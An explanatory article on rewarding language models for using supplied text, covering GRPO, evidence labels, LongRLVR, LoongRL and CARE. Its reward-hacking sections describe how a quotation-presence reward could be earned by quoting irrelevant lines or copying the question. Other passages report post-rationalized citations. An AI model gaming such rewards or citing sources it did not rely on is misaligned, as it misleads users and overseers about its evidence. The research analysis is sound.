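# Rewarding language models for using the text they are given, without labelled evidence

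## Supplied text, evidence labels and training by reward

A large language model can answer a question from its parametric knowledge, which is what it retained from training, or from its context, which is the text that a user or program supplies with the question. The context might be a contract, a clinical guideline or ten search results. Developers supply it because a model's parametric knowledge goes out of date and does not include private documents. When a program fetches the text automatically, this is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It works only if the model uses the text, which models do not always do.

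The footballer Anthony Gordon left Newcastle United for Barcelona in 2026, after many current models had finished training. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) used his transfer and others like it as test cases. If one of these models is given Gordon's current Wikipedia page and asked which club he plays for, it may answer "Barcelona", read from the page, or "Newcastle United", recalled from training. Only "Barcelona" is a grounded answer, meaning an answer that the context supports and that the model drew from the context. The context may also include a page about another winger. That page is a distractor, a part of the context irrelevant to the question, and it does harm mainly because it also contains the name of a club.

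### Correct, supported, and drawn from the text

Talk of "faithful" answers tends to run three properties together. An answer is correct if it is true. The context supports it if someone who read only the context could properly conclude it. And the model drew it from the context if the text, rather than memory, produced it. Each can hold while the other two fail:

| Case | Correct | Supported | Drawn from the context |
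|---|---|---|---|
| The context holds only the plot of a Batman cartoon. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model recalls Heath Ledger. | Yes | No | No |
| An outdated page puts Gordon at Newcastle. The model ignores the page and recalls Newcastle. | No | Yes | No |
| The model reads another winger's club off a distractor and gives it as Gordon's. | No | No | Yes |

Language models often recall correct answers that the supplied text does not support. *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (2024) reports that base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, frequently gave the right answer when none of the retrieved documents contained it, even though the prompt told them to decline in that case.

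A real case of support without correctness closely resembles the one in the table. In August 2026 Walters and colleagues asked a deployed model with web search whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. It ran one search, opened none of the 18 results, said yes, and cited an old article on PayPal's own site. Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss on 1 March. The log does not show whether the answer came from memory or from a stale search snippet. This is typical, because where an answer came from depends on what caused it, and the answer's wording rarely reveals that.

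The hardest combination to spot is a correct and supported answer that the model did not get from the text. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) names one way this happens, post-rationalization, in which the model chooses an answer without regard to the documents and then searches them for something to cite. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for it in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Given five passages and the Joker question, the model named Heath Ledger and cited the article on him. Khan and Bhuyan then pasted four words of the model's answer into a cartoon plot summary that it had not cited, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead.

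On one Wikipedia-based question set, the citation followed the pasted words for 52 of 371 cited sentences, or 14%. On a set built from web pages, the rate was 2.9%. The probe only detects citations that follow matching words, so the model could still have taken the name from the Ledger article and cited the wrong place. Either way, the citation is poor evidence of where the answer came from, because pasting in four words can change it.

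Grounded answers can also be false. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) showed models questions about real events alongside fluent, news-style passages containing planted falsehoods. They told the models to use both the passage and their own knowledge, and to give the answer they believed. GPT-5.1 still adopted the planted answer on 42.7% of questions about events before its training cutoff. Many of these false answers were grounded in the full sense. Training a model to rely on its context is therefore worthwhile only where the context is reliable.

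### How current models treat supplied text

Studies appear at first to disagree about whether language models rely on the text they are given or on memory. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment that swapped the names in passages and found that models tended to stick to memory. It also describes later work that found models readily defer to contrary evidence if it is coherent.

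Recent commercial models usually follow the supplied text when the test is simple. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the model had first stated its own answer in an earlier turn, Claude dropped to 85.1% and GPT-5.5 to 84.0%, and both fell to about 71% on the best-known third of the facts. Instructions had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, all five models in the study followed it every time.

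Models therefore have little trouble with a short, blunt sentence on its own, but realistic conditions are harder. Walters and colleagues gave models 50 outdated claims about sport to check. When the models had to find the right page in a list of search results, gemma-4-31b endorsed 14 of the 50, and it had not opened a page for any of those 14. It endorsed none when the page was already in the prompt. For gpt-oss-20b, the count fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50. The smaller qwen3-8b improved much less, from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49, so it still endorsed about one in six claims that the page in its prompt contradicted.

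They also used methods that read off which answer each layer of a model favours. In these tests the prompt itself asserted the player's old club, and the player's page gave the new one. In qwen3-8b's failures, the new club was ahead early in the upper layers but the old one overtook it in the final layers, so the page had an effect, but not enough to change the answer.

Other failures appear in much stronger systems:

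- *Misreporting a document the model disagrees with.* *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet relayed documents faithfully only 66.7% of the time when they asserted a claim that conflicted with its own view. Asked to reason step by step first, it managed 10.3%, often treating the source as parody or a thought experiment.
- *Answering when the text does not contain the answer.* *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs each question with one sufficient and one insufficient context. Models leaned towards answering in both cases, a habit closely associated with leakage of internal knowledge.
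- *Good answers with little support in the cited text.* In a scientific question-answering contest described in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), GPT-5.5 generally led the official scores but reached only 0.417 on an automatic measure of whether its citations backed its statements. A pipeline built to correct its own citations scored 0.758.

Telling a model to be more careful with a passage can make its answers worse. When Lai and Huang told GPT-5.1 to check the passage's reliability and then either answer from it or abstain, adoption of planted falsehoods rose from 42.7% to 74.8%. Accuracy on true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because the model declined to answer more often. Long reasoning can also cause problems. In *RecaLLM*, Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) found that open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were much worse at copying from the prompt after a stretch of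 reasoning than before it.

Prompting replaces some of these errors with others. The alternative is to train the model to use the text it is given, and the obvious training data is examples showing which text each answer is based on.

### Evidence labels

An evidence label, which some papers call a retrieval label, marks the parts of the context that support the answer. The standard source is *HotpotQA*, a set of about 113,000 questions on Wikipedia articles that Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) collected from paid crowd workers. Each worker saw two paragraphs, wrote a question that needed both, gave the answer, and marked the sentences that led to it, which the paper calls supporting facts.

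One of their examples asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of "Apple". The answer is Malfunkshun. Getting there takes several steps:

1. The paragraph on Mother Love Bone describes the band, names Andrew Wood as its frontman, and says that Wood died days before the scheduled release of the debut album, "Apple".
2. The paragraph on the album *Return to Olympus* says that its band's lead singer was Andrew Wood, "later of Mother Love Bone".
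3. The same paragraph names that band as Malfunkshun.

The label lists five of the eight sentences in the two paragraphs. One of the three it leaves out mentions Pearl Jam, a name a careless reader might wrongly pick. In one version of the test, Yang and colleagues also mix in eight distractor paragraphs.

A developer can use these labels to reward a model for the overlap between the sentences it quotes and the sentences a person marked. But the labels only mark which sentences support the answer. Even a perfect match doesn't show that the model relied on those sentences, because it may have already known the answer and found them afterwards.

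Most question-answering data has no such labels, because people can write a question and its answer without them. The builders of TriviaQA and SearchQA, for instance, started with existing question-answer pairs and later attached documents by automatic search, so no one had marked where the answers were in the documents. Adding the labels means paying someone to read every context closely, and for a long contract or a medical record that person has to be an expert. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Context Fidelity via Native Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, give this expense as a reason to reduce the need for labels.

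### Training by reward

Reinforcement learning can train a model without labelled evidence because it needs only a score for each response, not an example of the right behaviour. The model samples a response, the response is given a numerical score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score can come from a second model trained on human preferences or from a short program. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists common examples of such programs: a pattern match that checks the format, a comparison of the final answer with a reference answer, and a run of unit tests on generated code. A reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct is called an outcome reward. It is usually given once, at the end of the response, and doesn't show which of the preceding steps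 contributed to it.

Much of the work on grounding uses one training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model produces a group of complete responses, called rollouts, and each rollout gets a reward. If the rewards in a group of size $G$ are $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

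that is, the distance of its reward from the group's average, measured in standard deviations. Every token in the rollout receives this same advantage. A positive value makes those tokens more likely in future, a negative value makes them less likely, and the size of the value sets the strength of the push.

Suppose the model answers the Gordon question in four rollouts, and the answer is "Barcelona" in only one. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73, and each of the others has about −0.58. If two rollouts had been correct, the advantages would have been +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training therefore reinforces a correct rollout more strongly when fewer rollouts in the group are correct.

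Now let all four be right. Every reward equals the mean, so the numerator is zero for every rollout. The standard deviation is zero as well, which is why *DSPO* (2025) describes the advantage in this case as "zero or undefined"; in practice programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator and get zero. Four wrong answers give the same result. With zero advantages the reward contributes nothing to the update. (The weights may still move slightly, because GRPO also includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, but that penalty takes no account of the reward.)

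This matters more as training goes on. *DAPO* (2025) reports that the number of questions on which every rollout is correct keeps growing, so a shrinking share of each batch contributes to the gradient. To address this, it keeps sampling and discards groups whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong.

When a reward has several parts, each part can affect training only if it differs between rollouts in the same group. Adding a bonus $b$ to every reward in a group also raises the mean by $b$, so each difference $r_i - \text{mean}$ and the standard deviation stay the same. A bonus that every rollout earns therefore has no effect, however large it is.

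### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

No short program can determine from a response whether the model drew its answer from the text. A developer has to reward something measurable instead, called a proxy reward. Reward hacking usually means earning a high proxy reward without the behaviour it stands for. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups and never followed the track.

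Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea exact. Call a model's whole way of behaving, with all its probabilities, a policy, and write $J(\pi)$ for the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns. A proxy is hackable with respect to the true reward if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

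In words, some change of behaviour would raise the score and make things worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values all three rooms equally. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, then cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer, so the proxy is hackable. Rewarding both the attic and the bedroom fixes this if the robot always makes a definite choice to clean a room or leave it, but not if it can choose at random. For example, a robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten scores 0.9 on this proxy and has a true value of 1.9. If it switches to always cleaning the attic and never the kitchen, the proxy score rises to 1 while the true value falls to 1.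 Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies that may act at random, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward can't train a model. Language models sample their responses at random, so any useful proxy for grounding is hackable in this sense.

This definition covers what could happen, whether or not training ever reaches the bad policy, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that it is conservative. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a test based on the outcome instead. Under this test, hacking has occurred when the policy trained on the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy used for comparison.

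Both definitions apply to supplied text. Suppose a program rewards any response whose quoted words appear somewhere in the context. A model that reads Gordon's page and answers "Barcelona" without quoting anything gets no reward, while one that quotes an irrelevant line about his youth career and then answers "Newcastle United" from memory gets the full reward. The proxy is therefore hackable, but experiments are needed to show how far training moves models toward hacking it.

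## Why rewarding correct answers may not teach a model to use the text

A developer could try an outcome reward before designing a proxy for grounding. It needs a reference answer but no evidence labels, and a model that reads the context carefully should get more answers right. There are two arguments that this will not be enough, one about questions the model can already answer from memory and the other about questions whose answers depend on several passages at once.

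### Recalled answers earn full reward

The memory argument runs as follows:

1. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer.
2. The model can answer some of the training questions correctly from memory.
3. On those questions, a rollout that recalls the answer earns the same reward as one that reads it in the context, so GRPO gives both the same advantage.
4. Training therefore makes both kinds of rollout more likely, and nothing in the reward favours reading over recall.

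Suppose the model gets the Joker question again, now with the article on Heath Ledger in the context. In two rollouts it recalls Ledger from memory, in one it reads his name in the article, and in one it answers "Jack Nicholson". The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +0.58 and the wrong one about −1.73. Each rollout that used recall is reinforced as much as the one that used the article, so recall is reinforced twice as much in total.

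*AWM* (2026) illustrates the third step with a simulation of agents that take notes on a long document. The simulation sorts their attempts by whether the answer was right and whether the notes alone were enough to answer from. In simulated GRPO groups of eight, a reward for the answer alone did not distinguish correct answers with adequate notes from those without. This result is arithmetic and was not observed in a trained model, but step 3 relies only on the arithmetic. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) also rewards the answer alone, but on questions with no context, to study whether reinforcement learning can improve recall.

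The argument depends mostly on step 2. If a model is asked which club Anthony Gordon plays for and would answer wrongly from memory, it can get the reward only by reading the text, so an outcome reward does favour reading. The problem therefore grows with the share of training questions that the model can answer without the text, and a developer can reduce that share by choosing different questions.

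Models may also recall answers outright less often than the argument suggests. *MemoReason* (2026) tested models on altered documents with fictitious details. In 994 failures on reasoning questions about these documents, Olmo-3 7B-Think gave the answer from the original, real-world version only about 1% of the time. Familiarity still mattered, since models did worse on the altered documents. The test does not cover cases where memory and text agree, which matter most here.

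### Needed passages rarely turn up together

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that already appears in some rollout. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that training on checkable answers improves a model's first attempt, but rarely enables it to solve problems that it could not solve before that training, even with many attempts. This is a problem if a correct answer needs several passages and the model seldom finds them all.

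Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, turn this into a theorem. They divide the context into chunks and have the model list the chunks it considers relevant before it answers. Let $G$ be the set of chunks the question needs, $Z$ the set the model selects, and $p_j$ the probability that it selects chunk $j$. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The expected answer reward depends only on which needed chunks the model selected: $\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{ans}} \mid Z] = \mu_0 + f(Z \cap G)$. Here $\mu_0$ is what the model earns with none of them, for instance by luck or from memory, and $f$ never falls when another needed chunk is added.
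- Each chunk has its own adjustable score $s_j$, and raising the score makes the model more likely to select that chunk.
- Adding chunk $j$ raises the expected reward by at most some fixed amount $\bar\delta_j$.

The proof asks how strongly the answer reward pushes $s_j$ upward:

1. The push equals the covariance between the reward and the selection of chunk $j$. It is large if rollouts that select the chunk tend to earn more than rollouts that don't.
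2. Because the model either selects the chunk or does not, the covariance equals $p_j(1-p_j)$ times the difference in average reward between those two kinds of rollout.
3. That difference is the average gain from adding chunk $j$ to whatever other needed chunks the model has selected. If the question needs all of them, the gain is zero unless the rest are already there.
4. Let $\mathcal{E}_j$ be the event that the other selected chunks make chunk $j$ useful. Then

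$$0 \le \frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{ans}}]}{\partial s_j} \le p_j(1-p_j)\,\bar\delta_j \Pr(\mathcal{E}_j)$$

Suppose a question needs three passages, the model selects each independently with probability 0.1, and the reward is 1 if it selects all three and 0 otherwise. It selects all three with probability $0.1^3$, or once in 1,000 rollouts. With eight rollouts per question, only about one group in 125 contains a success. In the other 124, every rollout scores 0, so the reward has no effect. The push towards selecting any one passage is also small, because the model selects both of the others only 1% of the time: $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.0009$.

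Now pay the model 1 for each needed passage it selects. This adds $p_j(1-p_j) = 0.09$ to the push, a hundred times as much, because the payment for one passage doesn't depend on finding the others. Chen and colleagues prove this as their second result. The advantage shrinks quickly as the model gets better at selecting:

| Chance of selecting each passage | Chance of selecting all three | Push from the answer reward | Push from paying 1 per passage |
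|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.0009 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 51.2% | 0.1024 | 0.16 |

Chen and colleagues intend the proof to cover models that tend to select related chunks together, but step 3 holds only if selecting one chunk doesn't affect which others the model selects. If a model only ever selects the three passages together, with probability 0.1, the true push on each is 0.09, while the formula caps it at 0.009. Real documents can easily produce this kind of dependence. For example, a model that has found Andrew Wood's name in the paragraph on Mother Love Bone is more likely to select the other paragraph that mentions him.

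The assumptions also favour the conclusion. The model still has the whole context when it writes its answer, so it can use a passage that it never listed. If part of the evidence is often enough for a correct answer, neither $\Pr(\mathcal{E}_j)$ nor the bound is small. The GRPO version of the proof also leaves out the division by the standard deviation. That division makes a lone success in a group of eight count about three times as much, though it doesn't help in groups without a success.

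### The LongRLVR experiment

Experiments are needed to show how often these conditions hold in practice. Chen and colleagues built 46,000 training questions from books, scientific papers and code, using documents of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A program split each document into 64 chunks and grouped chunks with similar content. Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model, then wrote questions and answers about some of the groups and listed the chunks each answer needed, which served as the evidence labels. The same model graded its own work from 1 to 10, and Chen and colleagues kept the best question per document if it scored at least 9.

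*The Last American* is a novel about explorers in the ruins of a vanished people, the Mehrikans. One question is why the Mehrikans died out despite winning a naval war. The label for this question lists four chunks of text, which together cover the cause of the war, the battle, the climate and the nervous diseases that shrank the population.

They trained three models on these questions, once with a reward for the answer alone and once with an added reward for listing the labelled chunks. The tests were RULER-QA, which hides the material for multi-step questions in long artificial contexts; LongBench v2, which has multiple-choice questions on realistic documents; and LongReason, a synthetic multiple-choice test. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

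| Model | Test | Before training | Answer reward only | Answer and evidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | RULER-QA | 62.8 | 67.8 | 80.3 |
| | LongBench v2 | 30.4 | 32.4 | 36.2 |
| | LongReason | 49.3 | 49.6 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | RULER-QA | 65.0 | 66.9 | 78.7 |
| | LongBench v2 | 33.0 | 32.4 | 38.6 |
| | LongReason | 66.5 | 69.3 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | RULER-QA | 75.2 | 73.2 | 88.9 |
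| | LongBench v2 | 40.2 | 39.8 | 46.5 |
| | LongReason | 73.6 | 72.3 | 78.4 |

Models trained with the evidence reward scored higher in all nine comparisons, by 3.6 to 15.7 points. Rewarding answers alone did little for the two Qwen models, and the larger one scored slightly lower than before on every test. Rewarding evidence alone didn't work either. The 7B model's LongBench v2 score rose quickly and later fell back.

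During training, the share of labelled chunks that the model listed soon levelled off under the answer reward but kept rising under the combined reward. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the vanishing signal. That may be part of the reason, but an answer reward also gives the model no incentive to keep its list accurate, so the list could be poor even when the model had read the right passages.

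Question quality also mattered. When Chen and colleagues trained the 7B model on the worst-rated candidate questions instead of the best, its LongBench v2 score fell from 38.6 to 34.8, a loss of more than half the 6.2 points that the evidence reward had added. They also removed easy questions, which a model already answered well with the full document, but this filter does not identify questions that a model could answer without the document. *LongR* (2026) also says that outcome rewards are too sparse over long contexts, but it cites LongRLVR for this claim.

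### LoongRL: large gains from answers alone

In *LoongRL*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) obtained large gains from long-context reinforcement learning without a context reward. Their reward was 1 if the model's final answer contained the reference answer or vice versa, and 0 otherwise. The later paper *LongRLVR* nevertheless says in its subtitle that long-context reinforcement learning "requires" context rewards.

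They focused on the data, using a method they call KeyChain. They took questions from HotpotQA and two similar sets, padded each context with distractors to about 16,000 tokens, and hid the question in the text. Pairs of long random codes are scattered through the text, and each code leads to the next. The prompt gives only a starting code. If the model follows the right chain, it reaches the real question, while other chains lead to decoy questions.

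Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score across five sets of questions on long documents rose from 48.9 to 72.4, and the 14B version's rose from 53.1 to 74.2. Three of the five sets come from the same collections as the training questions, which inflates these gains. On LongBench v2, the 7B model gained only 5.0 points and the 14B model 7.0. Chen and colleagues' Qwen models gained 5.6 and 6.3 points on the same benchmark *with* an evidence reward. The comparison is rough because the starting models and test settings differ, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that training "requires" such a reward.

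Most of the improvement did not depend on KeyChain. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with the same amount of ordinary multi-step questions, the 7B model still reached 66.2. The method of checking answers mattered about as much as KeyChain did. The full recipe scored only 65.2 when a language model judged the answers instead of a text match.

LoongRL's success is compatible with the mechanism behind the vanishing signal, because Wang and colleagues made sure correct answers were not rare. They discarded every question that a 32B model answered correctly in all eight attempts or in none, leaving 72,000 of 277,000 questions. They also trained the 7B model on easier data first, because the KeyChain puzzles were initially too hard for it. Like an evidence reward, easier questions can give a struggling model some signal.

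The argument that a model can answer from memory is harder to dismiss. KeyChain forces the model to use the context to find the question, but not necessarily to answer it. One question hidden in KeyChain's sample data is whom Matt Groening named the *Simpsons* character Milhouse after. A model that finds this question may well be able to answer "Richard Nixon" from memory.

Other researchers have since had similar success with answer-based rewards. In *Beyond Reward Engineering*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on about 14,000 varied examples, which raised their average scores on seven long-context benchmarks by 7.2, 3.2 and 6.4 points. Training the same models on LoongRL's released data raised the averages by 4.6, 2.2 and 2.8 points. When the researchers added a reward from a language model that judged the reasoning, the average fell by 1.3 points. That judge had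 no evidence labels, so the result is only weak evidence about rewards that use them.

### Changing only the reward

The cleanest evidence comes from experiments that hold the data and the model fixed. Gao and Marttinen (2026) ran one in *MAVEN* on 9,000 questions, a third of them from LongRLVR's training set. Adding a reward for overlap with the labelled evidence raised LongBench v2 scores from 32.0 to 33.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 38.8 to 40.1 for Qwen2.5-14B and from 43.5 to 44.6 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Across the three models and three benchmarks, all nine scores rose, by 0.7 to 2.2 points, but these gains are far smaller than those Chen and colleagues reported.

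The reason is not obvious. Gao and Marttinen used fewer questions and a cold start. They also removed questions that a single passage could almost answer, which by the vanishing-signal argument should have made an evidence reward *more* valuable. But they also dropped multi-step questions that a 30B model always or never got right, which may have kept correct answers common enough for the answer reward to work.

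Whitecross and Rahimi's model copies passages from the context into its reasoning, and training normally rewards it for copying the right ones. When they trained it without that reward, its average on the RULER benchmark fell from 92.8 to 87.9, still well above the untrained model's 81.8. Some of the remaining gain over the untrained model probably came from the cold start and the mechanism that keeps copying exact, both of which they left in place. The model also largely stopped copying on tasks such as ranking search results and citing sources. It continued mainly where the answer was a piece of text to look up, as one would expect if an answer reward teaches a model to read only as far as the answer requires.

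An evidence reward is therefore helpful but not necessary, at least for raising scores on long-context benchmarks. It might still be necessary for questions that need many scattered passages, if the model starts out poor at finding them and there are no easier questions to train on first. The benchmark scores are only weak evidence against the memory argument, because they count correct answers, and a model that had only become better at recalling what it already knew would also score higher on questions it could answer without the text.

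## Rewarding quotations that appear in the text

The evidence rewards in LongRLVR and MAVEN reward a model for selecting the passages a question depends on, so they need labels that identify those passages. A presence reward is simpler to compute because it doesn't depend on which passages matter. The model marks some of its words as a quotation, and a program searches the context for those words and rewards the model if it finds them. This takes a few lines of code, with no evidence labels and no second model.

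*Improving Context Fidelity via Native Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* proposes CARE (Context-Aware Retrieval-Enhanced reasoning), a method that uses a reward of this kind. A CARE model reasons before it answers, and when its reasoning depends on the context, it should copy the relevant words between a pair of retrieval tags. During training, it earns the reward if the tags are present and all the text inside them appears in the context. The paper describes this as "a rather loose constraint", and even an irrelevant quotation satisfies it.

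There is still reason to expect this reward to help, because a language model chooses each word based on all the words before it. If it has just copied the right sentence from a long document, that sentence is nearby in the text when the model draws its conclusion.

### CARE's two training phases

A model that has never seen retrieval tags will rarely produce them, so GRPO would have almost no quotations to reinforce. Wang and colleagues therefore begin with a cold start, which is supervised training on example responses. They made the examples from HotpotQA, where crowd workers had marked the supporting sentences:

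1. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reads the context and answers the question. Its instructions are to note what it needs to know before each step that draws on the context.
2. A filter discards responses with the wrong answer.
3. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, receives the question, R1's reasoning and the labelled sentences. It inserts every labelled sentence into the reasoning word for word, usually just before the conclusion that depends on it.
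4. Another filter discards any result in which a labelled sentence is missing.
5. The retrieval tags go around the inserted sentences.

This left 7,739 examples. Wang and colleagues included the third step because, as they acknowledge, R1 may have answered from memory. But V3 adds the evidence after R1 has reached its answer, so some examples may contain quotations chosen to fit an answer that never depended on them. The model in training sees only the finished text, in which the evidence comes before the answer, so it may well learn to read before concluding, though this isn't guaranteed.

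The second phase is GRPO on ordinary question-answer pairs. The easier set is DROP, which has questions about short passages that often require counting or arithmetic. The harder one is MS MARCO, with longer contexts and longer answers. At step $t$ of $T$, each question comes from DROP with probability

$$\alpha_t = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \eta\,\frac{t}{T}\right)$$

and otherwise from MS MARCO. Wang and colleagues set $\eta = 1$, so training starts entirely on DROP, reaches an even mix halfway through and ends almost entirely on MS MARCO. They call this a curriculum. It ran for 350 steps, with five rollouts per question.

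Only the second phase is free of evidence labels. In the first, every quotation is a sentence that a crowd worker marked, so the model has trained on thousands of examples of well-chosen evidence before it receives any presence reward. The method still reduces the labelling needed, because a developer who wants a model for contracts can reuse HotpotQA's labels and needs only questions and answers about the contracts.

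Anyone repeating the experiment should check the training data first, because the ready-to-run example in the code repository, FoundationAgents' *CARE*, uses DROP and MuSiQue instead of DROP and MS MARCO. MuSiQue is also one of the paper's test datasets, so a model trained on it would have an unfair advantage in that test.

### Scoring a response

The total reward in the second phase is

$$R_{\text{total}} = 0.7\,R_{\text{acc}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{fmt}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{ret}}$$

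The answer reward $R_{\text{acc}}$ is the token F1 score, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. It combines precision $P$, the share of the model's words that are in the reference, with recall $R$, the share of the reference's words that are in the model's answer: $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. The model receives the format reward $R_{\text{fmt}}$ for putting its reasoning and quotations in their proper tags.

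The last term, $R_{\text{ret}}$, is the presence reward. Wang and colleagues describe it in words. If $q_1, \ldots, q_n$ are the quotations in a response and $C$ is the context, the plainest reading is

$$R_{\text{ret}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n \ge 1 \text{ and every } q_i \text{ occurs in } C \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The Hugging Face page for *Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct-CARE*, one of the trained models, includes an example short enough to score by hand. John went to see a popular new superhero film, and the ticket cost $15. The cinema charges $10 to $12 for regular screenings and $13 to $16 for special releases. The question is whether the ticket price was reasonable. The sample response contains quotations of the ticket price and both price ranges, an inference that the film probably counts as a special release, and the answer "Yes, the ticket price was reasonable."

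Suppose the reference answer is "Reasonable", which is the answer Wang and colleagues use for this story in their diagram of the method. Both quotations match the context exactly and the tags are in order, so $R_{\text{ret}}$ and $R_{\text{fmt}}$ are both 1. F1 scores usually leave out "the", so the answer has five words, of which one is in the reference. Precision is 1/5, recall is 1, and F1 is 1/3. The total is $0.7 \times 0.33 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.53$. Small changes to the response give quite different totals:

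| Response | Answer | Format | Quotation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample response, as published | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Exact quotations, answer "Reasonable" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| One quotation paraphrased, answer "Reasonable" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| No retrieval tags, answer "Reasonable" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Exact quotations, answer "Too expensive" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Exact quotations, answer "Not reasonable" | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 0.77 |

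In the last row, "Not reasonable" is wrong, but half its words match the reference, so it scores higher on token F1 than the correct full sentence in the first row. This matters less on DROP, where most answers are numbers or names, but the answer reward still favours brevity as well as accuracy.

A correct answer without quotations gets a higher reward (0.70) than a wrong answer with perfect quotations (0.30). But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which makes these weights matter less. Suppose all five rollouts answer "Reasonable" and one of them paraphrases a quotation. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.8, and the advantages are +0.5 for the first four and −2 for the last. If the fifth rollout had instead quoted exactly and answered "Too expensive", its reward would have been 0.3, but the advantages would have been the same. On questions that the model always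 answers correctly, a quotation error therefore counts as heavily as a wrong answer would. Once every rollout quotes exactly, the presence reward has no effect.

The paper and the repository's instructions leave two details of the check unspecified. The first is how closely a quotation has to match the text. A strict character comparison would reject a sentence over one changed capital letter or a missing comma, while a program that ignored case and punctuation would accept it.

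It is also unclear whether the question counts as context. It probably doesn't, since Wang and colleagues write on their project page that the quoted text must exist in "the original context", and their notation separates the question from the context. But the system prompt includes an instruction to quote relevant texts "in the prompt", and in the usage example on Hugging Face, the question and the context are in a single message. If the reward program searched that whole message, a model could earn the presence reward on any document by copying the question.

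### Results on ordinary and altered documents

Wang and colleagues trained three models and tested them on four sets of questions from LongBench, a collection of long-document tests. MultiFieldQA has questions about single documents from various fields. HotpotQA, 2WikiMQA and MuSiQue have multi-step questions over several passages. A fifth test, CofCA, uses Wikipedia passages altered to contradict the real world, and the correct answer is the one that follows from the altered text. All scores are token F1, as a percentage:

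| Model | | MultiFieldQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMQA | MuSiQue | CofCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | Before | 45.57 | 54.64 | 45.87 | 32.08 | 48.14 |
| | CARE | 49.94 | 63.09 | 75.29 | 51.00 | 61.83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Before | 46.94 | 58.47 | 46.96 | 30.78 | 58.38 |
| | CARE | 48.11 | 63.45 | 70.11 | 45.57 | 64.56 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Before | 47.58 | 61.94 | 59.05 | 37.99 | 64.40 |
| | CARE | 48.81 | 67.75 | 78.68 | 51.27 | 67.75 |

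Every score rose, but much of the improvement may have little to do with quotation. The untrained models barely reasoned. Wang and colleagues report that outputs from the LLaMA model and the smaller Qwen model averaged 6–25 tokens before training and 560–942 afterwards, so the comparison is partly between answering immediately and reasoning first. The gains also vary by dataset, from 20–29 points on 2WikiMQA, where the questions resemble those in the cold start, to 1–4 points on MultiFieldQA.

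CofCA is the most relevant of the five tests, because a model that recalls the real-world answer gets the question wrong. CARE added 13.7 points for the LLaMA model, 6.2 for the smaller Qwen model and 3.4 for the larger one. These gains are good evidence that the trained models make better use of the text, though some of the improvement may come from better multi-step reasoning rather than less reliance on recall.

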